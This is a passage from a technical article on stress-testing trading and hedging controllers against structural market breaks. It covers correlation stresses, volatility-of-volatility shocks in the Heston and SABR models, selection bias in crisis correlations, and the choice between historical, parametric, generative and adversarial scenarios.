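In the example, equities have a volatility of 12%, bonds 6% and commodities 25%, and all three are uncorrelated. The scenario then sets the equity–bond correlation to 0.10 and the equity–commodity correlation to 0.20. The correlation matrix would be valid with any bond–commodity correlation from about −0.95 to 0.995, but the most plausible value is 0.03. Commodity volatility also rises slightly, to 25.65%. The volatility of a portfolio of 50% equities, 40% bonds and 10% commodities rises from 6.9% to 7.6%.

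Chmielowski's formula gives this scenario a plausibility of about 0.80. The formula can rank scenarios by size, but it contains no data on how often correlations change, so its scores don't measure how likely any scenario is.

Commodity volatility changes because Chmielowski's definition of a correlation stress fixes the determinant of the covariance matrix rather than the individual variances. Chmielowski chose this definition because the usual one, which fixes the variances, depends on which assets the tester lists. For example, if the equity–bond correlation rises from 0 to 0.1 with both volatilities fixed, the volatility of a 60/40 portfolio of equities and bonds rises from 7.6% to 7.8%, and the volatility of the spread between them falls from 13.4% to 12.9%. For a controller that trades the portfolio and the spread as single instruments, this is a volatility break.

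For testing a controller, the usual definition still seems better. The controller trades a known list of instruments, and the test is meant to show what happens when their correlations change but their individual volatilities stay the same. A tester can fix all the volatilities and minimize the same distance over only the missing correlation, which again gives about 0.03 in this example.

Factor-based scenarios work well for a large book of similar assets, where every correlation is positive and a single parameter can express a change such as "regions drift apart". The most plausible completion is better for a few named pairs, including pairs whose correlation changes sign. The nearest valid matrix is best kept for small numerical faults caused by rounding or incomplete data, because it can change the intended scenario without the tester noticing.

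### Two correlation breaks in hedging

Mueller and colleagues repeated their before-and-after hedging test with correlation as the hidden parameter, again comparing static with refresh training.

One experiment uses the Heston model and changes the correlation between a share's price and its variance. The controller has sold a straddle and observes both the price and the variance, so only the correlation is hidden. When variance jumps, the straddle becomes more expensive and the seller loses money. The seller can offset some of this loss by holding fewer shares if the price tends to fall when variance jumps, or more shares if it tends to rise. A controller with an outdated estimate of the correlation may adjust its holding in the wrong direction.

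The other experiment uses two shares and a worst-of call, an option that pays the gain on whichever share has done worse, or nothing if that share has fallen. The shares' volatilities and correlation are hidden. Mueller and colleagues first changed only the correlation, then the correlation and one share's volatility together.

The table uses the same loss measure as the table for the volatility test. Its last two rows again show the pairs of old and new values with the largest gap in each direction.

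| Test market | Price–variance, static training | Price–variance, refresh training | Two shares, static training | Two shares, refresh training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static simulator | 19.85 | 19.87 | 2.61 | 2.63 |
| Refresh simulator | 19.99 | 19.93 | 2.66 | 2.61 |
| Pair that most favors refresh training | 18.47 | 16.98 | 4.77 | 3.79 |
| Pair that most favors static training | 21.41 | 21.46 | 0.81 | 1.16 |

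In the price–variance problem, the static-trained controller did worse than the refresh-trained one by up to 1.49 and better by at most 0.05, which suggests that refresh training has little downside. The two-share result was more balanced, with the static-trained controller doing worse by up to 0.98 and better by up to 0.35. Its advantage was proportionally larger, since the refresh-trained controller's loss was 43% higher in the static-trained controller's best case, while the static-trained controller's loss was 26% higher in its worst. Mueller and colleagues found that static training could do better when the correlation was unusually low both before and during the hedge. A firm that mostly hedges in such a market, and expects it to last, would have a reason to prefer static training.

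When the correlation did change, the static-trained controller's loss in the two-share problem depended heavily on the old correlation, while the refresh-trained controller's loss hardly did. The pattern was the same but weaker in the price–variance problem, where the results mostly reflect how much the difficulty of hedging varies with the correlation. Trading the share removes much of the volatility risk when the correlation is close to −1 or 1, but little when it is near zero.

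In the test that also changed one share's volatility, static training did slightly better when both changes were tiny. Otherwise refresh training did better, and its advantage generally grew with the size of the change. This advantage was larger after a fall in correlation than after a similar rise. Mueller and colleagues say this is because the worst-of call is harder to hedge when the shares move more independently.

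A refresh in the two-share simulator redraws both volatilities and the correlation together, so the refresh-trained controller had almost never trained on a market where the correlation jumped but the volatilities stayed the same. It still adapted well in the correlation-only test. This is some evidence that training on one kind of change can help with a slightly different one, though every value in the test came from the range used to train both controllers.

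### Stocks and bonds in 2022

For most of the two decades before 2022, US stocks and government bonds tended to move in opposite directions, and many investors relied on bonds to limit their losses when stocks fell. In 2022, inflation and rising interest rates pushed both down. The S&P 500 lost about 18% including dividends, and the Bloomberg US Aggregate, a broad index of investment-grade bonds, lost about 13%. A portfolio with 60% in the stock index and 40% in the bond index lost about 16%.

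As a rough illustration, with Chmielowski's volatilities of 12% for stocks and 6% for bonds, a rise in correlation from −0.3 to 0.5 increases the volatility of a 60/40 portfolio from 6.9% to 8.7%, or by 26%. A portfolio that takes equal risk in stocks and bonds relies more on one offsetting the other, so its volatility rises by 46%. If it borrows to reach a volatility target, as such portfolios often do, its volatility will be 46% above the target until its correlation estimate reflects the change.

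A year in which both assets fell is not in itself proof of a higher correlation, which measures whether returns deviate from their averages at the same time. Two assets with falling prices can still have a negative correlation from day to day. Chmielowski makes a related distinction between a joint move that is surprising under the forecast correlations and a lasting change in the correlations themselves. The size of the surprise is the Mahalanobis distance, which for two assets with zero expected return is

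√((z₁² + z₂² − 2ρ z₁ z₂) / (1 − ρ²)),

where z₁ and z₂ are the two returns divided by their volatilities.

With the same volatilities, the 2022 returns are at a distance of 3.1 if the correlation is −0.3 and 2.2 if it is 0.5. If returns are normally distributed, a year at least that extreme should occur about once in 130 years with the negative correlation and about once in 12 years with the positive one. The positive correlation makes 2022 much less unusual, but still unusual. Lower expected returns and more volatile bonds probably explain part of the rest.

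A simulated version of 2022 therefore needs at least three sets of runs: one that changes only the correlation, one that changes only the expected returns and volatilities, and one that changes all of these together. Replaying the historical year would give only the last set. For example, the portfolio controller of Yıldız and colleagues was tested on a period that included 2022, but its results for that year can't show which change it handled badly.

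### High correlation in volatile samples

Testers usually decide how large a break to simulate by measuring how correlations changed in past crises. Boyer, Gibson and Loretan showed in a 1997 Federal Reserve discussion paper that this measurement can be badly misleading. If an analyst selects only the days when one asset moved a lot, its measured correlation with another asset can rise even though the relationship between them never changed.

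Suppose two returns are jointly normal with a correlation of ρ, and the analyst selects days according to the size of the first asset's return. The correlation on those days is

ρ / √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²) × V / V_A),

where V is the first asset's variance over all days and V_A is its variance on the selected ones. Selecting large moves in either direction raises V_A, so the first asset accounts for more of what the second does, and the measured correlation goes up. For a true correlation of 0.5, the formula gives:

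| Days selected | Measured correlation |
|---|---|
| All days | 0.50 |
| First asset moved by less than one standard deviation | 0.30 |
| First asset moved by more than two, in either direction | 0.81 |
| First asset fell by more than two | 0.19 |

Comparing the second and third rows could mislead an analyst into thinking that correlation nearly triples in a crisis. The last row shows that the bias can also go the other way. Large falls vary less among themselves than ordinary returns do, so selecting only large falls lowers the measured correlation.

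The same formula applies when the first asset's volatility actually rises for a while. Suppose both assets normally have a volatility of 1, and the second asset's return is half of the first's plus independent noise. If the variance of the first asset rises to 5.7 times its normal value and the noise stays the same, the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.81. The rise is real, but a 1% move in the first asset still comes with a 0.5% move in the second on average, so the ratio for hedging the second asset with the first does not change.

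The tester can reproduce the crisis faithfully by raising the first asset's volatility and letting the correlation rise as a result. Setting the correlation to 0.81 while keeping both volatilities equal would change the correct hedge ratio from 0.5 to 0.81. A controller could then fail the test even if it would have hedged well through the actual crisis.

Selection bias also affects scenarios that stress correlation and volatility together. Packham and Woebbeking note that large changes in correlation tend to coincide with volatility shocks, and they stress both at once. Their figures imply that the London Whale portfolio's value at risk at the 99% level rises by 12% under the correlation stress alone, 55% under the volatility stress alone, and 74% under both. If selection bias had inflated the correlation effect, the joint figure would also be too high.

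A tester can check for this bias by fitting a constant-correlation model to the whole history, simulating data from it, and selecting days by the same rule used on the real data. If correlation on the selected days rises as much in the simulation as in the real data, the historical rise is not evidence of a correlation break.

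## Changing the volatility of volatility

Two markets can have the same average variance and the same correlations, while volatility is steady in one and erratic in the other. In the Heston model, which the economist Steven Heston published in 1993, the volatility-of-volatility parameter ξ controls this difference. The full model adds an equation for the share price S to the earlier one for its variance V:

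dS_t = μ S_t dt + √V_t S_t dW_t

dV_t = κ(v̄ − V_t) dt + ξ √V_t dB_t

Variance is the square of annual volatility, so V = 0.04 means a volatility of 20%. In the price equation, μ is the expected return and dW_t is a random shock. In the variance equation, a pull of κ = 4 closes half of any gap between V and its long-run level v̄ in 43 trading days on average. The size of the variance shocks depends on both ξ and √V_t, so they shrink as variance approaches zero. Their correlation with the price shocks is ρ.

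### A wider spread around the same average

The random term in the variance equation averages zero, so ξ has no effect on expected variance at any future date. It changes only the spread. In the long run, the standard deviation of variance is

ξ √(v̄ / 2κ).

With κ = 4 and v̄ = 0.04, raising ξ from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles this standard deviation from 0.028 to 0.057. In the long run, variance follows a gamma distribution with shape 2κv̄/ξ² and scale ξ²/(2κ), which gives the other figures in the table.

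| | ξ = 0.4 | ξ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation of variance | 0.028 | 0.057 |
| Average volatility | 18.8% | 16.0% |
| Days with volatility below 5% | 0.7% | 20% |
| Days with volatility above 40% | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| Daily price moves of more than 5% | 1 day in 550 | 1 day in 150 |

Raising ξ lowers average volatility even though average variance stays the same, because the square root compresses large values. A tester who checks the simulator by averaging volatility could mistake a correct ξ shock for a fall in the variance level.

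Very low volatility can be as dangerous as very high volatility. If the earlier controller with a 10% volatility target knew current volatility and had no cap on its exposure, it would take an exposure of 5 or more whenever volatility was below 2%. Volatility is almost never that low when ξ is 0.4, but it is on 8% of days when ξ is 0.8. It then changes by about 2.5 percentage points in a typical day, so it can more than double before the controller's next trade.

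The distribution of variance widens gradually after the break. If variance is 0.04 on the break date, its standard deviation reaches 38% of the new long-run value after 5 trading days and 69% after 20. A test that ends two weeks after the break will miss much of the effect.

### When variance can reach zero

Variance in the Heston model stays above zero if

2κv̄ ≥ ξ²,

which is known as the Feller condition. In the example, the left side is 0.32. The right side is 0.16 before the break and 0.64 after it, so the new market violates the condition and variance can touch zero. This is a legitimate market in the model, because the pull toward v̄ lifts variance off zero again, but it can break a simple simulator.

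The simplest simulator adds a normally distributed daily shock to variance. When volatility is at 5%, the next day's variance has a 0.7% chance of being negative if ξ is 0.4 and an 11% chance if ξ is 0.8. A negative variance causes an error when the simulator takes its square root. Replacing negative values with zero avoids the error but raises variance each time. By a rough calculation, this would raise average variance by about 5% after the break, mixing a small level shock into the ξ shock.

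A better method draws the next variance from a distribution with no negative values. The exact distribution is a scaled noncentral chi-square, and faster approximations exist. *Efficient Learning of Nested Deep Hedging using Multiple Options* (2023), for example, mentions the QE-M method, whose "quadratic-exponential" step matches the correct mean and variance of the next value. The break runs and their controls should use the same method, and the average simulated variance should be 0.04 in both.

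The tester could instead stop at ξ = 0.56, which satisfies the condition. That break is much milder, since it raises the standard deviation of variance by only 40%.

### Telling the shock apart from others

*The Efficient Hedging Frontier with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a higher volatility of volatility as representing "more volatile markets". This description conflates a higher level of volatility with larger fluctuations in volatility. The table starts from the training market and changes one parameter at a time.

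| Market | κ | v̄ | ξ | Average variance | Standard deviation of variance | Half-life of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.028 | 43 days |
| Higher ξ | 4 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.057 | 43 days |
| Higher level | 4 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.040 | 43 days |
| Slower return | 1 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.057 | 173 days |

Raising the level v̄ also widens the spread of variance, so a level shock includes some of the effect of a ξ shock, but a ξ shock does not change the average level. Cutting κ to a quarter produces exactly the same long-run distribution of variance as doubling ξ, but variance moves more slowly. A histogram of historical variance therefore can't show which parameter changed, so the tester also needs to measure how quickly variance returns to its average.

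A price jump moves the share price in a single step and need not change variance. A tester may be unable to distinguish it from erratic volatility by looking at hedging losses alone. *Deep Hedging under Rough Volatility* (2021) tested hedges in a model whose volatility fluctuates much more jaggedly over short periods than Heston's. In the roughest markets, losses were heavily skewed toward large ones, and more frequent hedging helped only slowly. Both features are also typical of hedging a share whose price jumps. A simulator should therefore record which shock it applied.

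Raising the volatility of volatility, ξ, makes variance respond more strongly to price moves, even if the correlation ρ between price and variance stays fixed. In the Heston model, a price move of r changes variance by ρ × ξ × r on average. With ρ = −0.7 and volatility at 20%, a 1% fall in the price raises volatility to about 20.7% if ξ is 0.4 and 21.4% if ξ is 0.8. Doubling ξ therefore doubles the adjustment that a controller hedging only with shares should make for this link. An extra set of runs with ρ = 0 removes the link and shows how the controller performs when shares can't hedge variance shocks.

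### What happens to option prices

An option's value depends on the variance the market expects over its life, so a break in ξ can change option prices on the day it happens. If ρ is zero and options trade at their expected payoff, a three-month straddle struck at today's price falls from about 7.8% of the share price to 7.3% when ξ doubles. Options with strikes far from today's price become more valuable, because extreme moves are more likely. A controller that had sold the straddle would make an immediate profit, whereas a level shock would have caused a loss. In a real market, sellers might demand a higher premium for the added risk, which would offset some of that gain.

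Recalculating every option price with the new ξ on the break date simulates a market in which prices reflect the change at once. This tests whether the controller can withstand the immediate change in the value of its positions and whether it can hedge afterward. *Finance-Informed Neural Network* (2024) used full repricing for a break in the level of volatility. Its hedges still used the training volatility, while the simulated share price and the option's value used the test volatility.

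Repricing can also give the controller information. Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi (2026), in *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a controller that hedges a call option with shares and a longer-dated option. It needs the second option because shares cannot offset variance shocks that are independent of the share price. The controller observes both option prices but not variance, so repriced options may be its first evidence of a change. The hedging network in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026), however, receives current variance in its Heston experiments. By Lorden's formula, an ideal detector that receives variance and is allowed one false alarm in ten years could detect a doubling of ξ in about 10 days. A controller that observes only share prices would need longer.

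The tester can instead keep pricing options with the old ξ, using each day's new share price and variance. This tests whether the controller detects a change that option quotes do not reflect, but it also leaves options mispriced throughout the test. A controller that keeps training could learn to buy underpriced options with strikes far from the current share price, and the resulting profit would come from the test design.

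Another way to hold prices fixed is to adjust the starting variance so that options cost the same before and after the break. The controller then gets no warning and no immediate gain or loss, yet every price is consistent with the new ξ. The drawback is that the level of variance changes too. It would have to be about 11% higher throughout for the straddle above.

A lagged repricing falls between these choices. The quoted price could be a weighted average of the old-ξ and new-ξ prices, with the weight on the old price halving every five days. This tests whether the controller can trade sensibly while option prices are still adjusting to the new ξ. The tester should average the prices, not their implied volatilities. The basic rules against riskless profit across strikes are linear in option prices, so an average of two valid sets of prices is also valid.

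Full repricing is the sensible default for most tests, and runs that keep the old pricing formula are a useful comparison. If a controller trades only shares, takes no option prices as inputs and holds its option to expiry, the choice of pricing method affects its measured drawdown but not its final loss.

### Hedging with the wrong volatility of volatility

The most direct evidence comes from *Gamma and Vega Hedging Using Deep Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which simulates a dealer who receives an average of one client option a day. Each option has 60 days to expiry, and clients are equally likely to buy or sell. The dealer trades shares every day, at no cost, to remove exposure to small price moves. The controller decides how much to reduce gamma (sensitivity to large price moves) and vega (sensitivity to changes in volatility) by trading a 90-day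 option at a cost of 1% of its value.

Their simulator is a version of the SABR model, in which volatility σ follows dσ = vσ dz and v is the volatility of volatility. They trained controllers with v set to 0, 0.15, 0.3, 0.45 or 0.6, then tested all of them over 30 days in a market where v was 0.3. The table gives the results for controllers trained on each of three measures of loss: the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, the loss exceeded in 5% of runs, and expected shortfall. The last row is for a simple rule that hedges all the vega.

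| Value of v in training | Mean plus 1.645 SD | 95th percentile loss | Expected shortfall, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.29 | 23.96 | 32.79 |
| 0.15 | 21.49 | 20.98 | 25.86 |
| 0.3 (correct) | 18.61 | 18.86 | 24.58 |
| 0.45 | 18.72 | 18.73 | 22.97 |
| 0.6 | 19.66 | 18.47 | 23.48 |
| Full vega hedge, no learning | 22.20 | 22.05 | 27.18 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that hedging performance is fairly robust, declining noticeably only when the training value is too low. That is reasonable for overestimates, but underestimates removed much of the controllers' advantage over the simple rule. Controllers trained on the true value beat the rule by 10% to 16%, while those trained on half that value beat it by only 3% to 5%. Controllers trained with constant volatility did worse than the rule on all three measures and hedged only 16% or 17% of their vega, compared with 31% to 37% for those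 trained on the true value.

Small differences in the table probably mean little. The controller trained with v = 0.45 had a 7% lower expected shortfall than the correctly trained one. An ideal controller trained on the correct value could do worse only by chance in the test runs, so training or sampling error must explain at least part of the difference. The 5% increase in expected shortfall at v = 0.15 could have the same cause.

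The asymmetry suggests testing increases in volatility of volatility before decreases, and training on values that are somewhat too high. However, overestimating raises trading costs. The controller trained at 0.6 to minimize expected shortfall spent 8.74 on trading, compared with 5.65 for the correctly trained one.

The market in this experiment had the same v from the first day to the last, so this was not strictly a break test. The controllers received the share price and the current gamma and vega of the portfolio and the hedging option, but no price history from which they could infer a change. Longer runs would also raise expected variance, because SABR keeps expected volatility constant while expected variance grows by a factor of e^(v²t) over t years. The effect is small over 30 days, but over a year expected variance grows by 9% if v is 0.3 and by 43% if v is 0.6.

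### Two changes at once

Oya (2024), in *Deep Hedging Bermudan Swaptions*, lowered the volatility of volatility. A swaption is an option to enter an interest-rate swap, and a Bermudan swaption can be exercised on any of several dates, in this case once a year from year four to year eight. Oya trained controllers to hedge one with swaps, ordinary swaptions or both, with no trading costs. He then ran them without retraining on 4,096 new paths in a market with half the volatility of volatility and the sign of every correlation between interest rates and volatility reversed. He also adjusted the starting volatility state so that the ordinary swaptions kept their original prices.

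Oya judges the hedges that use swaptions to be robust. The table shows three of the 20 combinations he tested, in hundredths of a percent of the swap's notional amount. He measures loss by comparing each outcome with the price the hedger should be willing to pay for the swaption, and he recalculates that price for each market. Subtracting the loss from the price gives the average proceeds in the worst 1% of outcomes, before deducting the cost of the swaption.

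| Hedge and outcomes used in training | Reported loss, worst 1%: original → changed market | Proceeds, worst 1%: original → changed market |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps only, worst 20% | 123.4 → 162.7 | 65.8 → 78.1 |
| Swaps and swaptions, worst 80% | 362.2 → 193.5 | 81.9 → 243.6 |
| Restricted swaption spreads, worst 80% | 48.9 → 47.6 | 385.2 → 385.7 |

The swaps-only hedge's worst outcomes improved in the changed market, but the reported measure made it look about a third worse. The reference price had risen from 189.2 to 240.8, so the same proceeds counted as a larger loss. A break test should measure both markets against one fixed price.

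The hedge that could trade swaps and swaptions freely improved greatly, but the experiment reversed the correlations and halved the volatility of volatility at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. The lower volatility of volatility probably caused most of the improvement, because most of the original correlations were weak, between about −0.26 and 0.08, and reversing them was a mild change. Two more sets of runs, one for each change alone, would show how much each contributed and whether they interact. Halving volatility of volatility usually makes hedging easier, so the good results are weak evidence about how the hedge would perform if volatility of volatility doubled.

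### A shock mainly to the level

In *Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang (2025) tests controllers on simulated volatility surfaces, which give the volatility implied by option prices for each strike and expiry. The shock multiplies the long-dated component of variance by 4 and the short-dated component by 2.

Multiplying every variance by 4 mainly changes the level of variance. In Heston terms, it quadruples v̄ and doubles ξ, but the spread of variance relative to its average stays the same. After this shock, a controller trained only for profit lost an average of 0.0415 per step in its worst 5% of steps, up from 0.0261. A strategy that never traded had nearly the same results in both markets, earning about 0.019 per step. Zhang trained each controller once and presents the results as a case study, so we can't tell from them how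 other training runs would respond.

Zhang's main argument is more relevant to option repricing. The controllers train in a market simulated by a neural network, which sometimes produces option prices that allow riskless profit. Zhang proves that, once simple strategies have captured nearly all the genuine profit, a controller can do substantially better in the simulation only by exploiting those pricing errors. A simulator that leaves option prices stale after a break could similarly reward a controller for exploiting them during training.

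A literature search found no newer test that changes ξ alone while a controller is running, though several recent papers use related models for other purposes. *Deep kernel hedging* (2026) evaluates its Heston hedges on 25,000 independent simulated paths, which vary the random draws but not ξ. Colombi and colleagues backtested their controller on S&P 500 options from 2019 to 2022 and found that it outperformed a standard hedge mainly when volatility was high. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (2026) also uses real S&P 500 options. Its controller trained on market data reduced tail losses by 3.1% relative to hedging small price moves alone. A controller trained with constant volatility gave no improvement, and one trained in a SABR simulator gave only part of the gain. This is consistent with the poor results for v = 0 in Cao and colleagues' experiment, but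 real markets differ from simulators in many ways besides ξ.

A cleaner study could follow *Robust deep hedging* (2021), which trained hedges on ranges of parameter values, then repeated the training with one parameter at a time held fixed. Fixing the parameters that govern volatility raised hedging errors considerably, while fixing the drift did not. Doing the same with ξ would show how much a controller gains from training on a range of ξ values.

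### February 2018 and August 2024

On February 5, 2018, the S&P 500 fell 4.1%, and the VIX, which measures the 30-day volatility implied by S&P 500 option quotes, rose from 17.3 to 37.3. On August 5, 2024, the S&P 500 fell 3.0% and the VIX rose from 23.4 to 38.6, after passing 65 before the New York market opened. The VVIX, which applies the VIX method to options on the VIX, rose above 150 on both days, from a usual level of around 90.

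The share index, the level of volatility and the volatility of volatility all moved together on both days, so neither is a good model for an isolated ξ shock. Doubling ξ in the earlier example wouldn't reproduce them either. In the Heston model, the daily change in volatility has a standard deviation of about ξ/(2√250), or 2.5 percentage points when ξ is 0.8. The 20-point rise in 2018 would be 8 standard deviations, and the 15-point rise in 2024 would be 6. To produce such days, a simulator also needs jumps in variance.

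The VVIX provides some evidence that more than the level of volatility changed. It measures the VIX's volatility relative to its current level, which in the Heston model is roughly ξ/(2√V). If ξ had been constant, the VVIX should have fallen as the VIX rose, but both rose. A higher ξ would explain this, but so would jumps in variance or a higher price for insurance against them. A tester therefore can't convert a VVIX reading directly into a value of ξ.

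The early-morning VIX spike in August 2024 also shows why a test needs to treat quoted prices with care. The VIX is calculated from the midpoint between bid and ask quotes, and those quotes can be very far apart when few people are trading. A controller that values its options at the midpoint could record a large loss at prices where nobody would trade, and might then close positions it could have kept.

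The two episodes also differed in how long they lasted. The VIX averaged about 11 in 2017 and about 17 in 2018, so the first looks partly like a lasting move to a less calm market. In August 2024 the VIX was back below 16 within two weeks. In a Heston market with κ = 4, expected volatility would still have been about 37% at that point. A test should therefore include a temporary rise in ξ that ends after about ten days. A controller that adapts well to the new market may still lose money if, after the old market returns, it keeps hedging at high cost as though volatility were still erratic.

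## Choosing scenarios that are plausible and unseen in training

A structural break is a useful test scenario if it could really happen and the controller has not trained on it. These requirements conflict, because the best proof that a break can happen is that it already has, and a past break is probably in the training data.

The four main sources of scenarios are replays of historical periods, parametric models with edited parameters, generative models fitted to data, and adversarial searches for the conditions in which the controller performs worst.

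### Historical replay

A replay runs the controller on recorded prices from a difficult period. Prices, volatilities, correlations and option quotes move together as they did then, including through links a modeler might not have thought to add, so the scenario is clearly possible. But the record contains only one version of each crisis. A replay can't test how the controller would have performed in 2020 if central banks had acted a month later, or if its own trades had moved the price.

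Bendatu and Lu (2026), in *Portfolio Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Context Rollout*, train a portfolio controller by finding the past days whose economic conditions most resemble today's and drawing next-day returns from a library built on those days. Their method can place an old shock in a new context, but it can't produce a set of returns that the library lacks.

It also creates a mismatch, because the controller might receive the reward for a simulated crash and then continue from the calm day that actually came next. Bendatu and Lu prove that the controller generally learns the wrong long-run values as a result, and they reduce the error by mixing in a continuation computed from the scenario returns.

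### Whether rankings from history carry over

Replaying historical data is a sufficient test only if the controller that does best on it usually does best in other markets too. *FORESIGHT-9* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four controllers, made by combining each of two systems that search for trading signals, FactorMiner and AlphaCrafter, with each of two large language models, gpt-5.6-terra and deepseek-v4-flash.

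Each controller learned from market data for January 2020 to July 2026. It then traded 15 markets, including share indices, commodities and government bond yields, in nine simulated futures that run to the end of 2035. The futures include a sovereign debt crisis, a currency crisis and a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Each controller ran once in each future, for a total of 36 runs. For the historical ranking, Luo and colleagues froze what each controller had learned by July 2026 and replayed it over the same market data.

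| Controller | Annual return in replay | Rank in replay | Median rank in futures | Futures ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorMiner, deepseek | 21.6% | 1 | 4 | 1 of 9 |
| AlphaCrafter, gpt | 18.8% | 2 | 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FactorMiner, gpt | 17.2% | 3 | 1 | 5 of 9 |
| AlphaCrafter, deepseek | 16.1% | 4 | 2 | 3 of 9 |

The rank correlation between the replay and each of the nine futures had a median of −0.80 and a mean of −0.42, and ranged from −1.0 to 0.8. A value of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

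This is weak evidence against historical tests because it compares only four controllers. Four controllers can finish in 24 orders, and 4 of those have a correlation of −0.80 or lower with any given ranking, so chance alone would produce such a value in one future out of six. The nine futures are also not independent checks, since they share a generator and the same four controllers. Luo and colleagues used one random seed throughout and claim no statistical significance.

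The replay also covers the data that the controllers learned from, so the top controller may have ranked first because it fitted those years most closely. The result is a good reason not to choose a controller by its in-sample record, but it doesn't show how well a careful backtest, with some years held out, would have predicted the same rankings.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty*, tested market makers on real prices from before and during a real market change. They used four US stocks that combine high or low liquidity with high or low volatility, in 2019 and again in 2020, when the pandemic began. Some of the market makers had trained against the worst market behavior within a set distance of an estimated model. This robust training helped in liquid stocks, but too much of it could reduce profit in illiquid ones,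 where cautious quotes leave few chances to trade.

Even this replay was only partly real, because Chen and colleagues used a formula to decide which quotes would have traded. In that formula, the chance of a trade depends only on the quoted spread. In their separate simulations, a price shock left the ordinary controller's average profit almost unchanged, while a fall in the chance of trading cut it by 77%. A replay of 2020 with a fixed formula for trades could therefore miss the fall in trading, the part of a crisis that hurts a market maker most.

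### Models with edited parameters

A parametric model can generate scenarios outside the historical record and change one property at a time, as in the last three sections, but it can't produce a mechanism that its equations lack. The Heston model, for example, has no trading halts or overnight price gaps, whatever its parameter values.

A scenario can also give misleading results because of features that nobody meant to test. In FORESIGHT-9, the scenario fixes each asset's price at the end of every stage of the crisis. The generator draws a path to that price and adds noise that must return to zero by the end of the stage. An asset that is 5% above its path with 50 days left will therefore lose about 0.1% a day relative to the path, on average. Anyone who regularly sells what has risen and buys what has fallen will profit from this.

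A rule that reset the portfolio to equal weights every ten trading days beat 31 of the 36 controller runs. It earned 70% on average, compared with 22% for an equal-weight portfolio that never rebalanced. Luo and colleagues warn that their construction may favor rebalancing. In the Hormuz future, one controller earned 86% even though its library of trading signals had emptied and its holdings had drifted toward equal weights. A tester looking only at its return would have concluded that it had adapted well.

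Every scenario set should include simple rules like these. If one of them does much better in the simulated market than it ever did in real ones, the tester should look for a flaw in the generator before comparing controllers.

### Generative models

A generative model is usually a neural network that learns to turn random numbers into data resembling its training sample. It can reproduce patterns that nobody has written down as equations. It can also produce as many new paths as the tester wants, but these add no information about the real market.

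*Synthetic Data for Portfolios* (Cetingoz and Lehalle, 2025) shows that generating more synthetic data does not correct an error the generator learned from a limited sample. Suppose the true value of a statistic, such as an average return, is θ, but the generator has learned θ + a. As the amount of synthetic data grows, its average converges to θ + a. If a is larger than the error b that the tester can accept, the probability that the synthetic average lies within b of θ falls to zero.

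If daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, ten years of data determine the average annual return only to within a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the generator's average annual return is also off by 5 points, the annualized average of 2,500 synthetic days has a 38% chance of being within 4 points of the truth. With 250,000 synthetic days, the chance drops to 2%, because the standard error shrinks by a factor of ten but the generator's error stays the same.

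Generators also tend to learn the wrong features for trading. Standard training rewards a close overall match to the data, which depends mostly on the combinations of assets whose returns vary a lot. But a portfolio optimizer divides expected return by variance, so it is most sensitive to the combinations whose returns vary least.

If two shares have equal volatility and a correlation of 0.95, their common movement makes up 97.5% of the total variance and the gap between them only 2.5%. According to a proof cited by Cetingoz and Lehalle, a simplified linear generator with a single random input would reproduce only the common movement. A controller trained on its output would learn that each share is a perfect hedge for the other. Practical generators have many inputs, but Cetingoz and Lehalle argue that they have the same tendency.

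One suggested check is to retrain the generator on its own output and see whether it recovers the pattern that matters for the application, such as how the profit from betting on price reversals varies with the holding period. A generator that fails is unsuitable, but passing doesn't prove that it matches the real market.

Simulated extremes are less reliable still. Ten years of daily data contain only 25 days in the worst 1%. Zhao, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Diachronic Sample Integration*, explain that training provides little feedback about such rare outcomes, so the simulated extremes depend heavily on when training stops. One saved version of a generator may leave out the largest losses, while another may produce unrealistic ones.

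Their remedy is to pool samples from several versions of the model saved during the same training run. This averages out some of the random error but leaves any error that all the versions share. By their formula, ten versions whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

Even a generator that works perfectly only draws new samples from the market it was trained on, so testing a structural break requires changing its inputs or its learned rules.

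### Adversarial search

In *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a generator that produces prices from past prices and 46 economic indicators, such as interest rates. During training, a second learned program, the adversary, changes the indicators by limited amounts to reduce the controller's reward. The controller doesn't observe these changes and has to infer the state of the market.

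Xia and colleagues tested the trained controllers on real prices of nine exchange-traded funds from 2021 to 2024. The adversary's effect is best isolated by comparing these controllers with ones trained on random changes to the indicators instead. Across eight of the funds, controllers trained with the adversary had an average annual return of 17.9% and an average maximum drawdown of 19.1%, compared with 13.2% and 24.0% for those trained with random changes. These averages exclude the ninth fund, which tracks the British pound, because its published figures for random changes are identical to those for an unrelated method, probably through a copying error.

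This is decent evidence for training with an adversary, but Xia and colleagues did not use their adversary to test the finished controllers. Their claim about the COVID pandemic also needs care, because March 2020 falls within the validation data (2018 to 2020) and their case study concerns a metals fund in 2022, when interest-rate rises and supply problems drove prices.

An adversary can find the worst scenario its controls allow, which is worse than a tester would find by hand, but it can't go beyond those controls. This adversary could raise interest rates, but it couldn't change how shares responded, because the generator's learned link between rates and prices stayed the same.

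Adversarial search can mislead testers when it finds a flaw in the simulator that they mistake for a weakness in the controller. Even on ordinary data, the correlations between instruments in Xia and colleagues' generator differed from the real ones by about 0.25 on their measure. This error was smaller than those of the other generators they tried, but it is as large as many of the correlation breaks a tester would want to simulate. The errors could be larger when indicators are far from their historical values, because the generator then has to extrapolate.

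### A plausibility check

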